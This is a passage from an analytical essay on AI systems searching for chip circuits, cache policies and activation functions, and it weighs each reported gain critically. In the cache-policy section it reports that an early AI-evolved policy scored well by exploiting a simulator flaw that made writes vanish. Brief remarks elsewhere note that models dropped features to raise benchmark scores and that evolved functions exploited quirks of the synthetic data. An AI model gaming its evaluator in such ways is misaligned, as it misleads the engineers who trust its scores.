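The final carries are the same whichever neighbours merge first, so the designer can choose the arrangement. Merging one bit at a time takes 63 merges in 63 steps. One well-known tree needs only six steps but uses 192 merges, which take up more area. Many useful adders lie between these extremes, and there are far too many arrangements to try them all.

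PrefixRL draws an arrangement as a grid in which each square stands for a possible merge. At every step the RL agent adds or removes one merge, and the program repairs the arrangement so that it still adds correctly. A synthesis tool then turns the arrangement into logic gates and measures the result. Apart from scaling factors, the reward is

$$r_t=w\,(A_t-A_{t+1})+(1-w)\,(D_t-D_{t+1}),$$

where $A$ is the circuit's area, $D$ is its delay, and $w$ sets how much the agent values a small circuit over a fast one. NVIDIA trained separate agents with different values of $w$ to get a range of adders. Each agent learns to predict the total reward that will follow from a change, so it can accept a change that makes the adder worse for now if a larger saving should come later.

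PrefixRL's 32-bit adders used up to 16.0% less area than earlier published designs with the same delay, and its 64-bit adders used up to 30.2% less. They also beat the adders from a commercial design tool, except at the lowest delay target. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best 64-bit adder had 25% less area than the commercial tool's adder at the same delay.

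These figures are more convincing than AlphaChip's because the reward came from synthesised circuits instead of a rough proxy. That made the search computationally intensive. Each 64-bit adder took about 35 seconds to synthesise, every GPU needed 256 CPUs to keep up with it, and training for the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU-hours, more than ASI-ARCH later used for its whole search. A chipmaker can justify this much computation because it uses the same adder many times. But the main comparison is with software that routinely produces adders, and nobody gave human circuit designers similar resources.

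PrefixRL also arguably passes the adoption test. NVIDIA says its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. That figure includes copies of the same design, so there may be far fewer distinct designs. NVIDIA doesn't say how much area the circuits saved on the whole chip. Designing arithmetic circuits is one of five stages of chip design in which the company uses AI, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

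### Language models that rewrite a chip's code

PrefixRL searches only one family of circuits. A language model can work on almost any digital circuit, because engineers describe circuits in code. This code, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies what the circuit computes in each clock cycle and what it stores in its registers. Synthesis software translates it into standard cells.

OpenAI has used its models this way on Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. Its engineers began with a small model, o3-mini, in early 2025. The models tried different logic for the same operation and different ways of dividing a calculation between clock cycles. They also found places where operations could share hardware or store fewer intermediate results. OpenAI later applied the approach to chips from AMD, a large maker of CPUs and GPUs. OpenAI reports some of the gains as improvements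 in power, performance and area (PPA).

| Circuit | Reported gain | Who vouches for it | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño vector unit | about 13% less standard-cell area | OpenAI's own estimate | the unit's share of the chip |
| Jalapeño matrix unit | about 10% less standard-cell area | OpenAI's own estimate | the unit's share of the chip |
| One multiplier in the matrix unit | about 15% less area, one clock cycle instead of two | OpenAI, from synthesis | the clock speed at which it was compared |
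| AMD flagship GPU | up to 14% better PPA | OpenAI | which blocks, and the split between power, performance and area |
| AMD's next flagship CPU | single-digit percentage gains in PPA across key blocks | AMD, according to OpenAI | the exact figures |

The multiplier is the most striking result because it takes one cycle instead of two and is also smaller. Doing the same work in fewer cycles usually takes more hardware, since more of the calculation has to happen at once. A redesigned adder in the same unit is about 15% smaller and still takes two cycles.

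Gains on single circuits shrink when averaged over a whole chip. For example, if the standard cells of the two units filled 30% of Jalapeño, an 11% saving there would make the chip about 3% smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, OpenAI had reported at the Hot Chips conference a 56% improvement for one multiplier but only 10% for an accumulator, a circuit that keeps a running total. The article also gives area savings of 10% for the matrix unit and 8% for the SIMD unit. "SIMD unit" is normally another name for a vector unit, and OpenAI doesn't explain why its later post gives 13% instead of 8%.

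OpenAI calls the Jalapeño changes "silicon proven", meaning that they worked in the manufactured chip. That is good evidence that the circuits are correct, but it doesn't support the percentages, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison.

AMD's processors are a harder test, because its engineers have been improving them for many years. OpenAI says the GPU gains amount to roughly a year of progress in under five months. It also says AMD has put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacture and added others to the files for future products. If so, the rewrites pass the adoption test at a company with good reason to be careful. But "up to 14%" is the best case, and OpenAI doesn't say how many proposals failed, how much computing the model used or how much time engineers spent reviewing its work.

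### Proving that a rewrite changes nothing

A smaller multiplier is useless if it gives the wrong answer for one pair of numbers in a billion. Testing can't rule this out, because two 32-bit inputs have $2^{64}$ possible combinations. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to get through them all.

Equivalence checking replaces the tests with a proof. The software feeds the same input $x$ to the old circuit $f$ and the new circuit $h$, then looks for an input on which they disagree:

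$$\exists x:\; f(x)\neq h(x).$$

If the checker finds an input on which the two circuits differ, the rewrite is wrong, and that input shows the engineer or the model where. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits agree on every input, including untested ones.

A circuit that computes $(a\land b)\lor(a\land c)$ uses three gates, but the equivalent $a\land(b\lor c)$ needs only two. Three inputs give eight cases, so a person can check on paper that the two circuits match. For large circuits, software uses logical rules to eliminate huge groups of cases at once.

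The simplest form of the check pairs each register in the old circuit with one in the new and compares the logic between registers. That won't work for a multiplier that goes from two cycles to one, because some of the old registers have no counterpart. A more general form, sequential equivalence checking, can prove that the new circuit produces the same results one cycle earlier. Engineers still have to make sure that the surrounding circuits work with the earlier result. Multipliers are also notoriously hard for these tools, which may run out of time before finding a proof or a mistake.

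OpenAI says its model used tools from Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. It doesn't name the method, but equivalence checking is standard. If the check produces a complete proof, engineers can accept a rewrite without fully understanding it or trusting the model that wrote it. The proof also rules out a dangerous kind of reward hacking, in which the model shrinks the block by mishandling a rare case.

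The proof shows only that the new circuit matches the old one, so any bugs in the old one remain. It doesn't cover inputs that engineers set the software to ignore, even if those inputs later occur. Engineers still have to measure power, speed and area separately.

### Two small processors

Equivalence checking suits rewrites that keep a block's behaviour, but reorganising a whole processor changes what happens in each clock cycle. To measure how well its models reorganise processors, OpenAI used two open-source cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both run RISC-V, a free and public set of processor instructions.

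In the first task, a model received a core's original RTL and had to raise its throughput, the number of instructions it executes per second. OpenAI estimated this as

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\text{IPC}_i\right)^{1/n}\times f_{\max},$$

where $\text{IPC}_i$ is the number of instructions the core completes per clock cycle on program $i$, and $f_{\max}$ is the highest clock frequency that the synthesis program Yosys predicts. Both factors matter. If a change raises IPC from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers the clock from 200 to 150 megahertz, throughput rises from 100 to 120 million instructions per second, a gain of 20% instead of 60%.

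The models had no access to the programs used for scoring, so they couldn't tailor a core to them. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. The best throughput observed for each core scored 1.0, the maximum.

The second task replaced the original RTL with written requirements and templates for connecting the core to the rest of the system. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tasks. On the first task, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average for both cores and used roughly 112,000 tokens each time. The second task brought higher scores than the first for each of the five models.

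OpenAI points out a flaw in the written requirements that may explain part of that difference. The models were free to drop features of the original cores, such as performance counters and some instructions. These take up space and add little speed on the test programs, so leaving them out may raise the score without making a better processor. OpenAI suggests requiring the missing features, tightening the area limit and checking the timing after physical synthesis.

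The area limit is very loose. PicoRV32 is a compact core, and its designers could have made it much faster with 16 times the space. The scores also compare models with one another, not with human designers. Although they are good evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work, they provide almost no evidence that the models outperform people.

### Cache policies and a cheat in the simulator

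Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to remove. The traditional policy, least recently used (LRU), removes whatever has gone unused the longest. Researchers have spent decades improving on it, and they hold competitions with shared simulators and test programs, so there are strong human baselines.

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the code-evolving system AlphaEvolve to write new policies in C++ and scored each one by its IPC in the ChampSim simulator. The search began with the code for Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on the standard benchmark. Akanksha Jain, one of Mockingjay's creators, also worked on ArchAgent, so the researchers knew their main baseline well.

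The largest gain came on traces (recordings of running programs) from Google's data centres, simulated on four cores. After two days, ArchAgent had a policy that beat LRU by 8.2%, compared with 2.9% for SHiP, the best earlier policy. The paper's headline figure of 5.3% is the difference between the two. On SPEC 2006, an older and heavily studied benchmark, the search took 18 days to find a policy 0.9% better than Mockingjay.

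The smaller number is better evidence of how ArchAgent compares with human designers, because people had tuned their policies for SPEC and not for Google's traces. Mockingjay did 9.5% worse than plain LRU on Google's traces, while ArchAgent could optimise for them directly. The final test used the same programs as the search, with longer runs, so neither result shows how ArchAgent's policies would do on unfamiliar programs.

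The policies contain new logic. One mechanism in the SPEC policy, "Hawks and Doves", gives each item in the cache a counter that rises to at most 3 as the processor reuses the item, and makes items with high counts harder to remove. The policy for Google's traces learns from every access to the cache, whereas SHiP usually doesn't learn whether an item was worth keeping until it removes that item.

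Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times faster than people had. The human development times came from the creators of the human-designed policies, and the comparison doesn't account for the computing cluster that ran the simulations. Human researchers also chose the starting code, wrote the prompts and checked that the winning policies could work in hardware. "There is still a lot of human guidance," co-author Sagar Karandikar said in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

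One early policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%, but only by exploiting a flaw in the ChampSim simulator. It instructed the simulated cache not to store certain writes. ChampSim doesn't support this, so the writes vanished, which saved cache space and memory traffic but would have lost data on a real processor. A check in the code should have stopped this, but the compiler removes that check when it builds the fast version of the simulator.

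### A competition with unseen programs

In a follow-up, *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the method more fairly, this time on prefetchers, which predict what data a program will need and fetch it early. They used the rules of a 2026 championship and scored the final design on a separate set that included programs they had not used in the search.

The resulting design was 3.8% faster than the competition's baseline and 0.3% faster than the human winner, BertiGO. It did best on a single core with limited memory bandwidth, where it was 4.6% faster than the baseline, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. On several cores it trailed BertiGO by about 1.5%. Simulating several cores is slow, so the search included those simulations only in its last stage.

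This narrowly passes the score test on programs outside the search. The researchers concede that the mechanisms are only somewhat novel and describe language models as good at combining existing ideas. They also had to organise the search themselves. The original ArchAgent had struggled to improve three levels of prefetcher at once, so they had the new version work on one level at a time before adjusting all three together.

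The search tried more than 12,000 prefetchers in its first stage alone. The best score kept rising, but the average candidate stayed near the baseline. A human architect, by contrast, can't run thousands of failed simulations and has to decide in advance which ideas to simulate.

### Judgement without a simulator

In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgement by giving four language-model agents 20 design problems, from cache policies to communication between AI processors, in three settings. In the first, the agent had a prepared simulator and could use its feedback repeatedly. In the second, it had the simulator's source code but had to set up its own experiments. In the third, it had only a description of the problem and data about the programs, and had to predict how well its design would do before submitting it.

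The table gives average performance relative to each problem's baseline, leaving out invalid designs. A score above 1 beats the baseline.

| Model | Prepared simulator | Source code only | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

With a prepared simulator, all four agents matched or beat the baseline on average. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to speed up an operation in which eight processors combine their data over a ring-shaped network. It first tried a method with fewer steps, but long-distance traffic made that method about four times slower. It then went back to the original method and split the data into smaller pieces, which cut the time from 15,775 cycles to 10,188.

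Without a simulator, only GPT-5.5 stayed above the baseline. The agents could usually produce a design that ran, but they were poor at judging how good it was. Of 56 valid designs in this setting, 31 were worse than the baseline, and in 19 of those cases the agent had predicted an improvement. GPT-5.5 wrote a program to predict performance for 18 of the 20 problems, but the resulting rankings typically agreed with the simulator on only about 60% of pairs of designs. Its predictions met the researchers' standard for usefulness on 15% of the problems.

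The agents rarely invented anything either. Among 72 submissions that involved writing code, the judge identified one new mechanism, a cache policy from GPT-5.5 that performed 9% worse than LRU. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, one of the models tested, so this count is only a rough guide.

Wang and colleagues conclude that today's agents are optimisation assistants and not independent architects. The evidence that agents can help with optimisation is solid, but many of the baselines were standard or default designs, so a score of 1.74 doesn't mean an agent beat an expert. The claim that they are not independent architects needs more caution. Each agent had one run per problem and setting, GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's processor test, and no human architects tried to predict the same results without a simulator, which they might also have found difficult.

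An agent's judgement also seems to improve once it has some feedback. In *AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a general coding agent chose hardware settings for an AI accelerator. It matched a specialised search method while running the simulator about 31 times per network layer, compared with about 1,125 for the specialised method. Most of the 1,125 runs went into a reusable set of training data, after which the specialised method needed only seven new runs per layer. Still, the agent started without such data, and its small number of runs suggests that it was reasoning about the results as well as sampling designs.

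### Whole processors

Some companies now claim that AI has designed an entire processor. The strength of such a claim depends partly on how close the design is to a finished chip. A simulation runs the processor as software. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, runs the logic on real hardware, but usually more slowly than a custom chip and with different power use. Engineers can measure the final speed, power use and reliability only on a manufactured chip.

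VerCore, a processor designed by the start-up Verkor's AI system, had reached only the first stage when Kundu described it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The system took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into a complete layout in an academic 7 nm design kit, without human help. In simulation, the processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz and is about as fast as an entry-level Intel chip from around 2011. The automation is impressive, but human designers passed that level of performance long ago.

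Architect Labs' Redwood, an accelerator for AI models, runs on an FPGA. Two human architects wrote its specification, and the company says its AI then wrote and verified the RTL and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. Architect Labs also claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano. Tom's Hardware notes that this figure is a projection for a chip nobody has manufactured, while the NVIDIA product is on sale.

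Jalapeño has been fabricated, but OpenAI doesn't claim that AI invented its architecture. VerCore and Redwood are one case each, and Igor Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware that the key question for AI design tools is whether something that works in five cases "works in general".

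## The search for activation functions

An activation function is a single formula, often one line of code. A search program can try thousands of them, and a person can read the best one and compare it with published formulas. This makes it unusually easy to check whether the program found anything new.

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum, $x$, through the activation function. The function can't be a straight line. As Lederer explains in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a network whose activation functions are all linear can compute only a linear function, however many layers it has. For example, doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

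Early networks often used the sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the network and multiplies it by the function's slope at each layer. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers the signal may shrink to about a millionth of its size unless large weights compensate. ReLU, or $\max(x,0)$, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, and it takes very little computation.

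ReLU's slope is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that receives only negative sums stops learning, although Lederer says it is unclear how much this matters in practice. People have proposed many alternatives, and the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) covers 400 functions. But the alternatives' gains over ReLU varied between networks, and in 2017 most practitioners still used ReLU.

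### The 2017 search

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built their formulas from a part they called the core unit:

$$b\big(u_1(x_1),\,u_2(x_2)\big).$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unary functions, which take one number, and $b$ is a binary function, which combines two. In the simplest case, both inputs are $x$. If $u_1$ is the cosine, $u_2$ returns $x$ unchanged and $b$ subtracts, the result is $\cos(x)-x$. The researchers listed 25 unary functions, including powers, exponentials and sines, and 10 binary ones. With the full lists, one core unit has $25\times25\times10=6{,}250$ possible settings, few enough for a program to try them all.

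Feeding the output of some core units into others gives around $10^{12}$ formulas. For these larger spaces, the researchers used an RL controller like the one from the 2016 architecture search. In both kinds of search, they scored each candidate function by using it in place of ReLU in a small image classifier, ResNet-20, training the network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, and measuring its validation accuracy.

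Simple formulas performed best. The top ones used only one or two core units, and most of them fed the unaltered $x$ into the last operation, as ReLU does. Formulas with division mostly failed because their output explodes when the denominator gets close to zero.

A function that suits ResNet-20 may not suit a bigger network, so the researchers retested eight of the best on three larger ones, with five training runs each. They say that six of the eight carried over. That is generous to $\min(x,\sin x)$, which scored 74.3% with a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 when ReLU scored 83.7%. Only two functions matched or beat ReLU on all three networks. One was $\max(x,\sigma(x))$. The other, which the researchers chose to study further, was Swish:

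$$f(x)=x\cdot\sigma(\beta x).$$

The number $\beta$ can be fixed or learned during training. With $\beta=1$, Swish turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, while ReLU gives 1 and 0. Its lowest value is about −0.28, near $x=-1.3$. As $x$ becomes more negative, the output rises back towards zero, so an input of −5 gives −0.03. A very large $\beta$ makes Swish almost identical to ReLU, and $\beta=0$ makes it the straight line $x/2$.

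### Results on ImageNet

The table gives top-label accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Figures for the first two networks are medians of three runs, except for GELU on Mobile NASNet-A, where only one run had finished. GELU is a human design from 2016. The next column shows the best result on each network among the six human-designed alternatives to ReLU.

| Network | ReLU | GELU | Best human alternative | Swish, $\beta=1$ | Swish, learned $\beta$ |
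|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.7 (PReLU) | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 80.2 (Softplus) | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 (PReLU) | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 (Softplus) | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.6 (Softplus) | 79.3 | 79.3 |

Swish beats ReLU on every network, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. These networks had been designed around ReLU, which if anything put Swish at a disadvantage. But ReLU was a weak baseline for accuracy. Compared with the best human-designed alternative for each network, Swish with a learned $\beta$ is ahead by 0.2 points on one network, level on three and behind by 0.3 points on one.

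Swish's main advantage is that it works well in almost every network. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did well on the larger image networks but badly on translation, where it scored 23.6 on one test set compared with ReLU's 27.8. PReLU, which learns a slope for negative inputs, did worse than ReLU on Inception-v3. Swish is a good choice for an engineer who can't test seven functions on each new network.

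### A function people had already proposed

Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a curve very similar to Swish in June 2016, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. GELU multiplies $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below $x$. It turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16. They also suggested replacing $\Phi$ with the sigmoid, which gives $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, and named that function the SiLU. Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya proposed the same formula for networks trained by reinforcement learning in February 2017, and the Swish paper followed in October.

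Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with $\beta=1$ is equivalent to the function in Elfwing's earlier work. They call that case "Swish-1" and report its results separately. They treat GELU as a competing function and note that it resembles Swish with $\beta=1.4$, but they don't mention that GELU's creators had suggested the SiLU.

The only new part of the formula is therefore the adjustable $\beta$, which adds very little. In the ImageNet table, learning $\beta$ helps one network by 0.2 points and hurts another by 0.1. In translation, fixing $\beta$ at 1 gave better scores on three of the four test sets.

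The researchers had also made the function easy to find. One of their ten binary functions was $\sigma(x_1)\cdot x_2$, a kind of gate that human-designed networks had used for decades. To produce Swish, the search only had to set $x_1$ to $\beta x$ and $x_2$ to $x$. Swish therefore fits in a single core unit, a space small enough to try every formula without the RL controller. The paper doesn't compare the controller with random search, so it offers no evidence that learning helped in the larger spaces.

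Still, the rediscovery shows that the method works. Out of thousands of formulas, the program picked a good one that people had already proposed for other reasons but few had noticed. People designed the broad set of tests on image and translation networks that did much to make it better known.

### From Swish to SwiGLU

EfficientNet used Swish, and MobileNetV3 used an approximation of it that takes less computation. In language models, Swish became common in combination with the gated linear unit (GLU), which other researchers had introduced in 2016. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's creators, combined the two in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020).

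Between its attention layers, a Transformer has feed-forward layers. The original version multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix, applies ReLU and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer's SwiGLU layer computes

$$\big(\text{Swish}_1(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2,$$

where $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One branch controls how much of the other passes through. If an entry of $xV$ is 2 and the matching entry of $xW$ is 1, the product is $0.73\times2=1.46$. If the entry of $xW$ is −5, the product is about −0.07, so the gate is nearly shut. The subscript 1 means that $\beta$ is fixed at 1, so SwiGLU uses the version of Swish that people had already proposed.

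*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared these functions in Transformers with 223 million parameters. The table shows the final loss, where lower is better.

| Function | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.865 | 1.832 |
| GELU | 1.863 | 1.807 |
| Swish | 1.865 | 1.806 |

Replacing ReLU with Swish in an ordinary layer made no difference. Adding the gate while keeping ReLU lowered the loss by 0.033, and using Swish inside the gate lowered it by another 0.026. GELU did just as well as Swish inside the gate, so without the 2017 search, language models could have used the GELU version and performed almost as well.

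The 2017 search could not have found SwiGLU because it considered only functions that turn one number into one number, and a gated layer needs two inputs. This restriction let the functions replace ReLU without any other change to the network. Shazeer found SwiGLU through a small search by hand, trying a handful of sensible combinations and measuring them, rather than deriving it from theory. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), he attributed the success of these layers to "divine benevolence", and the reasons for it are still poorly understood.

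SwiGLU has been widely adopted. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it the most widely used variant in recent large models, and Liu and Zhou's *Ghost in the Kernel* (July 2026) still describes it as the modern activation function for them. Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), so do the dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, while Google's Gemma uses a GELU gate.

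### A different function for each task

Ramachandran and colleagues wanted one function that would work everywhere. Bingham, Macke and Miikkulainen (2020) argued in *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* that finding a different function for each network and dataset would bring larger gains. The evolutionary search in Bingham's dissertation, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours, comes from this paper.

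That search barely beat ReLU on CIFAR-10, but the results on CIFAR-100 are clearer. The best function from an exhaustive search of 3,456 formulas averaged 74.2% accuracy over 50 training runs, compared with 73.2% for ReLU, also over 50. With that many runs, the one-point difference isn't luck. The best function that evolution found in a space of 41 billion formulas averaged 74.0% over 15 runs, so as on CIFAR-10, evolution did no better than the exhaustive search.

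The function that scored 74.2% is $\arctan(x)\cdot\min(x,0)$, which looks strange because it is zero for positive inputs. Its mirror image works equally well, because a network can reverse the sign of a neuron's input by reversing the signs of its weights. That mirror image is $x\arctan(x)$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, so it resembles ReLU but rises more slowly near zero and more steeply for larger inputs.

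The researchers also tested specialisation on a narrower network, again using CIFAR-100. ReLU scored 71.0% and Swish 71.1%. A function found for the first network on CIFAR-10 scored 72.1%, and one found for the narrower network on CIFAR-100, $\sigma(x)\cdot\operatorname{erf}(x)$, scored 72.6%. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. About two thirds of the gain over ReLU came from the transferred function, and the remaining half point came from specialising.

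Training details made a bigger difference than any of these functions. Bingham and colleagues' main CIFAR-100 experiment used the same type of network, Wide ResNet 28-10, as one of the 2017 retests, but ReLU scored about 73% in their experiment, compared with 77.8% in 2017. Swish, which had slightly beaten ReLU in 2017, sometimes made training stall in their setup and averaged 49.6%.

*Efficient Activation Function Optimization through Surrogate Modeling* (Bingham and Miikkulainen, 2023) describes a search that needs less computation. The researchers first trained three networks with each of 2,913 functions, many of which left the network no better than guessing. They then looked for properties that could predict a function's accuracy before training, and settled on the function's shape and a measure of how strongly the untrained network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights.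 A simple program that used both properties to choose which function to try next found better functions than random search, averaged over 100 repeats. Random search also reliably found functions that beat ReLU, which again suggests that ReLU is easy to beat.

The new method needed only tens of training runs to find improvements in a space of 425,896 functions. On CIFAR-100, its best functions beat ReLU by 0.9 and 1.2 points on two networks, and Swish by 0.8 and 0.7. On ImageNet, with a small vision Transformer, the best function scored 63.96%, compared with 61.39% for ReLU and 63.83% for Swish. These ImageNet figures come from single runs, so the 0.13-point lead over Swish is weak evidence that the function is better.

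Several of the best functions closely resemble Swish. When the researchers tested the best functions in ResNet-50, a larger network, the top one reached 77.8% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for ReLU. It is Swish with its sign reversed, multiplied by a second gate. The second-best function, 0.05 points behind, is Swish divided by about 1.05.

For a network that mixes convolution and attention, the best function found was $\operatorname{erfc}(\operatorname{Softplus}(x))^2$, where erfc is one minus the error function. Its curve is S-shaped, a type designers had mostly given up on. At the start of training, the network used only the middle of the curve, which behaves like a rectifier such as ReLU. By the end, it was also using both flat ends. Bingham and Miikkulainen suggest that S-shaped functions may deserve another look.

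### Functions written as code

These searches all combined building blocks that people had listed. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to remove that restriction. The search space was every Python function that turns an array of numbers into another of the same size, within a limit on the number of arithmetic operations.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, also changed what they were looking for. They wanted functions that help a network cope with data unlike its training data. The search started from ReLU and repeated these steps:

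1. A language model rewrites earlier functions and explains why the new versions should generalise better.
2. The evaluator trains a small network, with three layers of 64 units, on synthetic data for 50 steps. The data come from polynomials, waves or equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.
3. It tests the network on inputs outside the training range. A network trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5, for example, has to predict values between 0.5 and 1. The smaller the error, the higher the score.

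Early in a typical run, the language model rediscovered known functions such as Swish and GELU. It then combined familiar parts in new ways, and the functions from this middle stage transferred best to other tasks. Later, it wrote functions that used the average and spread of a whole batch of data. Scores kept improving, but the functions now exploited peculiarities of the synthetic data. One is about a hundred lines long and mixes Chebyshev polynomials with an imitation of quaternions, which are four-part numbers.

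The most successful functions are much shorter:

$$\text{GELUSine}(x)=\text{GELU}(x)+0.1\sin x,$$

$$\text{GELU-Sinc}(x)=\text{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right).$$

GELU-Sinc enlarges GELU's output by up to half near zero and hardly changes it for large inputs. For an input of 0.5, it gives 0.46, while GELU gives 0.35. According to the language model's comments in the code, an earlier version multiplied GELU by the wave directly, which could flip the sign of positive inputs and shrink large ones. Vitvitskyi and colleagues warn that such explanations may be wrong but say they can suggest hypotheses to test. They themselves suggest that the repeating wave helps a network extend a pattern beyond the data it has seen.

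They then trained standard networks with the new functions. In CLRS-30, a network learns to imitate algorithms such as quicksort. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64. The molecule task is to predict which compounds block HIV replication, and its test set contains chemical structures that were not in the training data. In the table, lower is better for synthetic error and higher is better for every other measure.

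| Function | Designer | Synthetic error (thousandths) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) | CLRS-30 (%) | Molecules (AUC × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | people | 93.1 | 94.7 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| GELU | people | 78.8 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 75.8 |
| GELUSine | AlphaEvolve | 54.7 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 76.5 |
| GELU-Sinc | AlphaEvolve | 68.7 | 94.8 | 73.9 | 88.7 | 77.6 |
| Turbulent | AlphaEvolve | 29.8 | 88.6 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 75.5 |

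GELU-Sinc does best on the two tasks that test unfamiliar data. It beats GELU by 1.3 points and ReLU by 2.5 on CLRS-30, and by 1.8 and 2.0 on molecules. Vitvitskyi and colleagues say that it does so without sacrificing performance on image tasks. That is true compared with ReLU, but it scores 0.6 points lower than GELU on ImageNet, a gap as large as Swish's gain over ReLU on Inception-ResNet-v2. GELUSine does slightly worse than GELU on CLRS-30, the task closest to what the search was meant to improve.

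The synthetic score predicted the final results poorly. Turbulent, which uses batch statistics, had less than a third of ReLU's error on synthetic data but was 12.5 points worse on ImageNet. For the three AlphaEvolve functions in the table, the ranking by synthetic error is the exact reverse of the ranking by average score on the standard tasks. Other functions that used batch statistics also did badly on images, and some ran out of memory.

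The gains need retesting. The paper gives one figure per task, with no spread between training runs, and GELU-Sinc stands out partly because the researchers could see how all their candidates did on these same four tasks. The paper also does not compare the method with random search or with the 2017 building blocks, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributed. The researchers did try many other constants in functions of the same form, and AlphaEvolve's choices beat most of them on the synthetic data.

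### What such gains are worth

A gain of half a point or a point can be useful when it takes only one line of code. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that a year of architecture work, from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2, had raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Swish added about 0.6 points to Inception-ResNet-v2. SwiGLU's gain was larger. In the 2021 Transformer comparison, it lowered the loss by 0.059, about two thirds as much as the Switch Transformer did with five times as many parameters.

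Switching from ReLU to a smooth function brings a one-time gain, and later searches found little beyond it. In 2023, the best function for the small vision Transformer beat ReLU by 2.6 points on ImageNet, but Swish already beat it by 2.4. In 2026, the best of the new functions on ImageNet only tied with GELU, which was ten years old. Accuracy on familiar data seems close to the limit of what a better activation function can achieve. Performance on unfamiliar data may have more room to improve, since the earlier searches didn't aim for it.

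Improvements like these could build on each other only if a better activation function led to a better designer of activation functions. Swish couldn't do that, because the networks it improved classified images and translated sentences. With AlphaEvolve such a loop is at least possible, because a language model writes the activation functions and language models use such functions themselves. Vitvitskyi and colleagues say that significant improvements of this kind might eventually feed into self-improving systems, but they tested their functions on image classifiers and graph networks and have not yet tried one in a language model.

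## Optimisers, learning algorithms, kernels and training code

Programs have searched not only for architectures and activation functions, which are parts of the finished network, but also for better ways to train networks and run them quickly. Gains here could spread further, because a faster training method can help train every later model, including the language models that now do much of the searching.

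### Lion, an optimiser found by program search

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of training data. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error changes as that weight changes. Humans designed AdamW, the usual optimiser. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This stops very large gradients from causing enormous changes to the weights.

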